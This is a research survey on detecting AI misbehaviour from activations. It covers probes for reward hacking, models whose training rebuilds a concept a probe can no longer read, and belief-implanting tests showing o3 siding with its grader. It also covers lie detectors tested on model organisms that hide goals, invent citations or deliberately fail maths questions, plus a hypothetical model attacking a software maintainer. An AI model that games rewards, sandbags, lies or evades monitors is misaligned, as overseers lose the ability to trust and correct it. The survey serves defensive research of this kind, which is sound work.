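*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studied the reasoning that leads up to a hack. It compared activations from passages where a model moved towards a hack with those from passages where it considered hacking and declined. The two sets of activations had something in common, which the researchers suspected was only a sign that the model was about to act.

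To check, they took stretches of reasoning that contained neither hacks nor refusals to hack. They looked for a direction that separated tokens 20 to 60 places before the end from tokens at least 200 places before it. On eight new runs, the direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a probe that used only the token's position. Activations moved along this direction before honest actions as well as hacks, so a probe that relied on it would raise many false alarms.

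But once the researchers had removed this direction, what remained still moved differently depending on whether the model was going to hack, decline to hack or do something else. So the activations do seem to contain information about which action is coming, at least once the model has started to weigh up a hack. This fits with Fomin and colleagues' results if intentions of this kind form during the reasoning and are not present when the model first reads the prompt. It also means that someone reading the reasoning might often get the same warning, and the probe would add most where the model does not write its deliberation down.

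An agent with a high reading for reward hacking may still not hack if it has no opportunity. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studied agents in simulated households and an online shop. Training on examples of reward hacking carried over to the actions the agents chose, especially where the environment let them score well without doing the task. The researchers concluded that a monitor needs to take into account the environment as well as the activations.

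### Training a model against its own probe

If a probe can detect reward hacking, developers may want to penalise the model whenever the probe fires. Fel and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning and reduced hacking without harming honest performance. But a model might learn to evade the probe while continuing to hack.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers applied the penalty. It can influence only which answers the model learns to give, or it can also directly adjust the activations that the probe reads. When the researchers allowed direct adjustment, the original probe became much worse at detecting hacks, even though hacking had gone down. A new linear probe trained on the changed model did work. In a related experiment on flattery, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new probe's AUROC was perfect.

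They used a very small network to study how a concept can persist after it is removed. When they removed the direction that carried a piece of information, training rebuilt the information along another direction that later layers could read. They then repeated the removal at regular intervals. With at least 20 training steps between removals, a linear probe could read the rebuilt information. With ten steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in it, but a small neural network explained 99%. The network being studied still used the information, since its accuracy was 0.80 after a fresh removal, close to the best possible 0.806.

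This was a toy network trained once, and Fel and colleagues say they do not know whether their mostly favourable results on larger models will hold for the most advanced ones. The practical lesson for reading intentions is to retrain and retest a probe after the model's training changes, because a probe that detects nothing could mean either that the model no longer plans to cheat or that it now represents the plan elsewhere.

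### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

Researchers can study a model's goals by changing one of its beliefs and seeing how it acts, rather than by looking for a goal inside it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether a model tries to do what its developers want or what it thinks will score well with the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In ordinary training these two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from good behaviour which one a model has.

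The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If R is how often a model writes code in the first way, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

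where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes it easier to compare behaviours that start out common with ones that start out rare.

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They also had to set two authorities against each other, because early experiments with only one couldn't show whom the model was trying to please. In those experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

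To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was built to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and completing a task.

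| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

This is strong evidence that the later version's honesty depended on what it thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues got a similar result with an OpenAI model that others had trained to reward-hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

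The method doesn't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that wants to score well so that developers won't change it. The researchers tested mainly coding tasks, and models did not always recall the implanted beliefs. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents also made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes such an effect only if it is equally strong in both.

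Behavioural tests also do not show whether a model is thinking about its grader at a particular moment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings from methods that examine internal states. An activation monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished easily hacked environments from harder ones, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This last result matters most because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

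### A hypothetical attack during a security test

Suppose a company is testing a model's hacking skills and gives it internet access. The model submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Investigators then have to work out what the model meant to do.

One possible defence is that the model thought the maintainer was part of a simulation. To test this, the investigators could replay the scenario and tell the model that the maintainer is a real person who is not part of the test. If the attacks stopped, that would give the defence some support, though the model might have stopped only because it realised someone was checking its behaviour.

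If the attacks continued, the investigators still would not know whether the model had believed them. It might have accepted that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, or it might have treated the statement as part of the test. This problem led Højmark and colleagues to implant beliefs through training.

Internal evidence would be most useful on this question of belief. If a decoder showed that the model represented the maintainer as a real person while writing the malicious code, the defence would fail. If it showed that the model represented the whole exchange as staged, the attack would look more like a reckless mistake than a willingness to hurt someone. Neither finding would settle whether the model intended the harm. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, that depends on whether the harm was part of its reason for attacking or only a side effect of completing the task.

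## Detecting lies from brain recordings and activations

People lie when they say something they believe to be false, usually to mislead someone. To detect lies, a decoder therefore has to pick up what the speaker believes and whether the speaker has chosen to say something else. Suppose a woman leaves a coffee mug on a desk and a colleague takes it without her knowing. If both say the mug is still on the desk, he is lying and she is sincere. He would be lying even if someone else had put the mug back without his knowing. A decoder that tracked only the facts would wrongly label the woman's statement a lie while the mug was gone, and would miss the colleague's lie once it was back.

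### Lie detection in a scanner

According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, most people correctly judge whether a stranger is lying only about 54% of the time, and police officers, magistrates and psychiatrists do no better. Researchers turned to fMRI hoping that lying would be easier to detect in the brain than in the face.

Researchers usually scan volunteers while they lie in response to some questions and answer others truthfully, then compare the two sets of scans. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains that this comparison assumes the truth is the natural answer, so a liar has to suppress it, and this conflict should show up in the scans. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that most studies found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during deception.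 But the results varied, and even experiments with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another.

An average difference between two sets of scans does not show whether a particular person is lying. According to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, researchers have often claimed accuracy of 90% or more for individuals, but they tested willing and fairly relaxed people under controlled conditions. A defendant has far more to lose, may have rehearsed a story for months, and can ruin a scan by moving. Two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, marketed lie detection by brain scan despite these problems.

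Suppressing the truth takes effort, but so does trying to remember what happened on a particular evening. A test that measures effort might therefore flag an honest witness with a poor memory and miss a practised liar. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* gives some support to the second worry. The experiment measured blood oxygen in 32 young adults by shining light through the skull. Signals from brain regions involved in suppressing responses could identify people who lied infrequently, but not people who lied often.

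Another difficulty is that someone who lies for money is also being selfish, so a decoder may detect the selfishness rather than the lie. In 2024, Sangil Lee, Ming Hsu and colleagues trained decoders on scans of people who could profit by misleading another player in a game. The decoders also predicted choices in a control task that involved no deception, so much of what they detected was not specific to lying. The researchers removed much of this overlap by training decoders to predict deceptive choices while ignoring whatever predicted choices in the control task. This method only works for rival explanations that researchers have thought of and built a control task for.

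### *United States v. Semrau*

An American federal court considered fMRI lie detection in the case of Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of defrauding Medicare and Medicaid. The prosecution had to prove that the fraud was intentional, and Semrau offered brain scans by the company Cephos as evidence that he had billed in good faith. One scan indicated that he was truthful about one set of charges, but another indicated that he was lying about a second set. Cephos attributed the second result to tiredness, repeated that test and concluded that he was truthful.

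The trial court excluded the scans in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. Nobody knew how often the method went wrong outside the laboratory, and specialists had not generally accepted it for this use. At 63, Semrau was also older than the volunteers in the studies. The head of Cephos acknowledged that he could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only whether he had been truthful overall. This is a serious limitation, since a fraudster could tell the truth about most of a story and lie about the part that matters.

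Even a perfectly accurate scan would have shown only what Semrau believed, at the time of the scan, about his intentions years earlier. People can misremember their motives, and someone who had wrongly convinced himself that he acted in good faith would have passed.

### What counts as a lie by a language model

AI researchers can avoid some of these problems, because they can save a model's activations at the moment it lies. They still have to decide what counts as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for what they call knowing falsehoods. If C is all the text before a reply, including any written reasoning, the reply contains a knowing falsehood when it asserts some statement s and

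Bel(¬s | C)

which means that the model, given C, believes that s is false. The statement can be true by accident, as with the mug that someone put back. The definition leaves out any intention to deceive, and it also leaves out misleading truths. A model that hid a failure by mentioning only the tests its program had passed would not count as lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for saying that a model believes a claim: clear evidence in the text, what the model says when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and training that required it to take the claim to be true. They call a falsehood contextual if a careful reader could catch it from evidence in the text. Most others are introspective, meaning that a reader would need to know something about the model to catch them, as with a false denial of a hidden goal. The researchers trained their probes on contextual falsehoods,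 whose labels stay the same whichever model reads the text, and then tested whether the probes could detect introspective ones.

### Identical denials

The standard collection of model lies is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies that four models produced themselves. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, the benchmark's main probe performed near chance on most of the datasets.

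In the hardest dataset, a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, for instance about biological weapons. If it has already shown that it knows the answer, a denial counts as a lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal in Mistral Small, where most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on this dataset reached about 0.95. They suggest that, compared with honest answers, plain fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge shift a model's activations in opposite directions.

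A high score on this dataset can also be misleading. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies claim knowledge. Sorting replies by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected the Llama replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

To separate lies from honest denials, the researchers looked for a direction that reflects knowing an answer. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They put the same scripted denials after every question, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. On Llama's identical denials, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793, but one in forty random directions scored at least 0.733. Almost any direction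 would pick up some difference between the lies and the honest denials, because they were replies to different questions.

Among the other models, the direction clearly beat random directions on Mistral, narrowly beat them on Qwen, and did not beat them on Gemma, though the Gemma test included only 34 lies. There seems to be some signal of knowledge behind these denials, but it is much weaker than the scores on the full dataset suggest.

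### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Most tests of lie detectors use models that researchers have told to lie, but the lies people worry about come from models that have acquired a goal during training and conceal it. Cooney, with David Africa and Geoffrey Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on both kinds of model.

For lies on instruction, they gave 31 open models trivia questions along with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying. The models ranged from two billion to a trillion weights. The team compared four detectors:

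- **The Apollo probe**, from the company Apollo Research, learns from activations recorded while a model states facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** learns from activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** uses no activations. It asks 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions after a statement and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
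- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the reply.

All four worked better on more capable models. This is mildly encouraging, though the models had no particular reason to hide their lies from a detector.

For lies instilled by training, the team first checked whether existing model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They surveyed seven families and found little evidence that most did. One earlier model, trained to treat every user as a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of test cases. Such a model may have learned to recite a denial without believing anything that contradicts it.

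The team then made 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models. Some secretly assumed the user's sex, some invented citations in answers about AI safety, and others deliberately failed maths questions in English. The researchers wrote instructions describing each behaviour, collected a model's answers under those instructions, and then trained the model on the answers without the instructions. They kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as whether a model used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French. The newer Qwen model acted on its belief about the user's sex in 78% of such cases.

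| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, lies from training | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge, which reads the model's written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had discarded lies that did not show in that reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

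The drops in balanced accuracy overstate how much information the probes lost. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. The team had set the thresholds using ordinary replies to everyday requests, and those thresholds no longer suited the new models. The remaining information doesn't help much in practice, because anyone auditing an unfamiliar model would have the same trouble choosing a threshold.

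The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the team only instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's sex secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance, so they could not detect this kind of lie even in a model without special training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model, so its poorer performance on the trained model seems to be an effect of the training.

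### A miscalculated threshold

Cooney's team also corrected an influential 2025 result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging only 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney's team could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

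The probe scores every token and averages the scores over a reply. The threshold should therefore be the average score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and found the score that 1% of tokens exceed. The two thresholds can be very different. Suppose 98 replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two short replies have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. Only 20 of the 9,820 tokens have high scores, so a threshold just above 0.1 flags fewer than 1% of tokens. But it flags two replies in a hundred, twice as many as intended. A threshold that is too low catches more lies but also raises more false alarms than the researchers reported.

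### Better results on the same models

Four months after Cooney's team published, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on seven of the same model organisms, plus the Bird Labs model, which they built. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of contextual falsehood. In a typical transcript, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, then says whether its answer was accurate. Their main probe was a small neural network that could combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

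The researchers asked each model organism about its hidden goal, which it falsely denied having, and about goals it lacked, which it honestly denied having. They then deleted the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and ran the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final reading was the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions, which cancels anything about the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

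They also tried a much simpler method that uses only the model's output:

self-report = log P(No) − log P(Yes)

This can work even if the model doesn't admit that it lied. If it gave "No" a probability of 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest denial, it would nearly always answer "Yes" in both cases, but the lie would still get the higher score.

| What the model hides | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe catches with at most 2% false positives |
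|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| An animal-welfare agenda | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Failing maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

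The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. But the median was 0.908, against 0.913 for self-report, so on these lies the researchers learned little from the activations that they could not have learned from the model's own probabilities. In Aletheia's Quest, a recent lie-detection contest that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the winner among methods with access to activations likewise relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

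Self-report works only if the model can report accurately on itself. When Cooney's team asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely said it had them between 17.5% and 20% of the time. Two ordinary Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A developer could presumably also train a model to give "Yes" a high probability whatever it had just said. A probe might work better in that case, but Cooney's team did not test this.

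The results in the last column of the table are less encouraging than the AUROCs. With at most 2% of honest denials flagged, the probe missed more than half the lies on six of the eight models.

The model that fails maths questions was the hardest to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have believed it had the goal in those conversations. In its reasoning, it tended to write "I am trained to underperform", where another model would write "I know the user is male". When they put an example of the model failing a maths question earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

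A simpler explanation for the improvement is that, with a wrong answer already in the conversation, the denial contradicts something in the text, which is the kind of falsehood the probe had learned to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues had also labelled these denials as lies partly because the written reasoning mentioned the goal. Since they took that reasoning as evidence of belief, it is awkward to doubt the belief when the probe misses the lie.

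Another of their tests involved no special training. Models from Chinese companies sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the researchers asked six models 90 such questions. For every model except the smallest, all the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This result covers only the clearest cases, because the researchers excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers as neither fully truthful nor maximally deceptive. Their judge also assessed whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it. However, the same models sometimes answered truthfully, which makes it more likely that they had the correct information when they answered falsely.

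### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Cooney's team emphasise balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A fairer comparison uses AUROC for both probes and leaves out the Bird Labs model. The median AUROC is then 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the newer probe.

The more flexible probe accounts for somewhere between half of this gap and all of it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes on single layers, as most earlier work did, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The rest could come from several other differences, which they did not test separately:

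- The Did-You-Lie probe learned from answers about which country a city is in, and the newer probe from a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods.
- Cooney's figures average over two generations of Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one.
- Cooney's team compared lies with answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them with honest denials of other models' goals.

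In this comparison, the newer probe also read activations from transcripts that still included the model's reasoning, which mentioned the hidden goal. Some of its success may therefore depend on information that anyone could have found by reading the reasoning. The results in the table above are better evidence on this point because the researchers had deleted the reasoning.

The two teams disagree less about whether anyone should rely on these detectors. The probe misses most lies when its false-positive rate is kept low, so the caution that Cooney's team recommend still applies. But Hollinsworth and colleagues show that a probe trained on one kind of falsehood can detect another kind that a reader could not, which the earlier results gave little reason to expect.

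Another problem with experiments on specially trained models is that a probe trained on one model that lies and another that tells the truth may learn to recognise the models instead of the lies. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, gave pairs of identical models extra training on different random samples of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could then tell which model in a pair an activation came from, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

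In the example at the start, where two models gave the same denial, the probe separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. It was not trained on those denials, so it could not have memorised which model was which, but a fixed difference between the models might still have raised one model's scores. The results in the table avoid this problem because each compares lies and honest denials from a single model.

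### Lies told in character

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the earth is flat. Whether this is a lie depends on whose belief counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a lie because the ordinary assistant says that the earth is round. It uses this definition because a false answer can harm a user whatever caused it. Its dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas, including a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

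Several existing probes at first seemed to work. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a persona and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers then put both answers after the same persona instruction. In a separate test, they made the correct answer break a formatting rule. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes they tried:

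| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same persona instruction | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus false answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

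The scores in the last column suggest that the first three probes had largely learned to detect disobedience. Models usually tell the truth because they were trained to, so in most data an honest answer is also an obedient one. The researchers' own probe, in the bottom row, was trained on data that included questions where the model had to disobey an instruction to answer correctly, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is more impressive because its training data included no personas.

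The probe probably still responds to things other than lying. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona instruction.

The same question about personas arises with the Bird Labs model, which promotes that company's chips only to enterprise customers. In this case, the persona's own belief seems to be the right standard. The instructions for enterprise and free-tier users differ in only one line. In tests, when enterprise customers asked about chips, the model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions. When free-tier users asked, it recommended Bird Labs in answer to none of 159. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal.

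When an enterprise customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. The word "enterprise" can't explain this, because the honest denials in the comparison followed the same instructions. When a free-tier user asked, the probe flagged 2% of the denials at the same threshold, about the rate expected if they were all honest. This fits the idea that the free-tier persona has its own belief about the goal, in which case it is telling the truth.

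With free-tier users, however, denials about Bird Labs still tended to score higher than honest denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. This might be a trace of the enterprise persona's goal, or it might only mean that questions about Bird Labs produce different activations from questions about other subjects.

Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may find nothing if the persona that would cause harm is not active during the test. An auditor who questioned this model only as a free-tier user would get an honest denial and a reassuring probe reading, and would not learn what the model was recommending to enterprise customers.

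## How much a reading proves in a particular case

Suppose an auditor asks an unfamiliar AI model whether it has a hidden goal, and a probe flags its denial as false. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on the model that promotes Bird Labs, it flagged 94% of false denials and 2% of honest ones. Even if the probe works equally well on the new model, the chance that this denial is a lie depends on both rates and on how likely the model was to have a hidden goal before the auditor used the probe.

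### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines a reading with what we already had reason to think:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

H is a claim, here that the denial is false, and E is the evidence, here the flag. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence. The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the chance of a flag if the denial is false (0.94), and P(E | not H) is the chance of a flag if it is honest (0.02). If the auditor's prior is 10%, the flag raises the probability of a lie to 84%, but if the prior is 0.1%, the flag raises it to only 4.5%.

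Statisticians call the ratio of P(E | H) to P(E | not H) the Bayes factor, which is 47 here. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong, but a claim that was unlikely beforehand can remain unlikely even after strong evidence.

### Reverse inference from brain activity

Neuroscientists often infer from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process was taking place. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) criticised this practice, known as reverse inference. One of his examples is an fMRI study in which the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was more active when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding, but this would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

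Suppose a mental process occurs in 10% of cases, and a brain region is active in 80% of the cases where the process occurs and 30% of the cases where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve the process, and the region is active in 80 of them. It is also active in 270 of the other 900. So when the region is active, the chance that the process occurred is 80 out of 350, or about 23%.

Poldrack estimated the real figures for part of Broca's area, which neuroscientists have long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 published comparisons. The area was active in 19.1% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't, a Bayes factor of 2.3. If the chance that someone was using language started at 50%, activity there would raise it to 69%, and a lack of activity would lower it only to 47%. Smaller regions were more informative, with a factor of 4.5 for a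 cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. These estimates are rough because the database sorted mental processes into very broad categories.

A trained decoder usually has a larger Bayes factor than activity in one brain region, but not always. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 2% of honest denials, it flagged only 5% of the lies told by the model that deliberately fails maths questions. That gives a Bayes factor of about 2.5, so a flag on that model would be roughly as informative as activity in Broca's area.

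Poldrack recommends choosing tasks that are likely to engage the mental process in question and looking for supporting evidence in behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas provoked emotion, and supported this with the finding that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others than to reject them. This advice is sensible, but a higher prior doesn't make the scan itself any more informative. If the task and the behaviour already make the process likely, much of our confidence comes from them.

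### Rare lies and frequent false alarms

A detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would be better than most of those in the previous section. If one in 1,000 replies is a lie, then in 100,000 replies it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only about 9% of the flagged replies would be lies.

| Share of replies that are lies | True alarms, 1% false-positive rate | True alarms, 0.1% false-positive rate |
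|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% |

The detector's balanced accuracy in the middle column is 97% in every row. This is why *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which discusses detectors for AI-generated images, calls accuracy on balanced tests a poor guide to how a detector performs in use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of true alarms across a plausible range of base rates, since the real rate is seldom known. It also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, such as large money transfers, where deception may be more common.

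Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found a similar problem in an experiment with AI agents. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another spent up to 20 rounds pressing it to reveal the secret. A probe read the first agent's activations just before each output. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, the probe caught 82% of the leaks, but only about a quarter of the outputs it flagged were leaks. Stopping an agent at the first alarm would also have halted most of the harmless episodes, because each episode had many outputs that the probe could wrongly flag.

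Companies that monitor their agents face these problems on a much larger scale. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents, and deception affected less than 1% of the traffic. A detector that flagged 1% of ten million honest records would produce 100,000 false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold

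A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more lies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, illustrates this with an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes the test has an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than the reviewers would expect from a real polygraph.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
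|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The reviewers found neither outcome acceptable and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. They thought a similar test could be more useful with criminal suspects, because a much larger share of them are guilty. The National Research Council considered a test with an AUROC of 0.80, set to catch half the people who lie. It calculated that someone who failed would have an 81% chance of being deceptive if half the people tested were deceptive, but a 0.4% chance if only one in 1,000 were.

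The right threshold also depends on what will happen to the person or model that the detector flags. If C is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of ignoring a true one, it is worth acting when the probability of a lie is above

C / (C + M)

If M is 100 times C, the threshold is about 1%. Reading a transcript takes little effort, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being right may well justify reading one, but it would not justify dismissing an employee. The National Research Council recommended that, if agencies screen employees at all, a failed polygraph test should lead only to further investigation. It noted that doctors who screen for a rare disease can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but that no such test exists to follow a failed polygraph.

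Running a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors like the one above made independent errors, alarms from both would raise a prior of one in 1,000 to 90%. But if both detectors respond to an instruction to play a role, and that instruction caused the first alarm, the second alarm adds no evidence.

### When the labels are in doubt

These calculations require the detector's hit rate and false-positive rate, which researchers measure on examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that we don't have the examples we need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Much of what researchers have labelled as deception may be something else.

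Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be trying to fool its owner, or it might have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit seems more likely. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think that, in such a narrow task, this was more likely a habit than a plan to conceal the bias.

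A model may also be playing a role. One test prompt casts it as a secret service agent with reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its denial like a scene from a thriller and described the agent snapping to attention. When asked who was most likely to have written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Perhaps Gemini was no more trying to deceive its reader than an author who writes a lying character.

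Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Gemini was probably not just staying in character. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

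When test examples are mislabelled, a bad detector can score higher than a good one. Suppose 100 statements are labelled as lies, but 20 of them are really role-play. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80 and appear to miss a fifth of the lies. A detector that merely recognised the style of the test prompts could flag all 100.

One possible remedy is to ignore intentions and look only for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Smith and colleagues think this makes examples easier to find but raises the same three problems. A model might give a false answer by reflex or in character, or might have come to believe it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying AI agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. In a conversation, researchers may have only two conflicting statements and no action to show which one the model believes. But a model's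 actions are still harder to interpret than an animal's, because we can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, whereas a model's goals are often as uncertain as its beliefs.

### Verifying a belief without the detector

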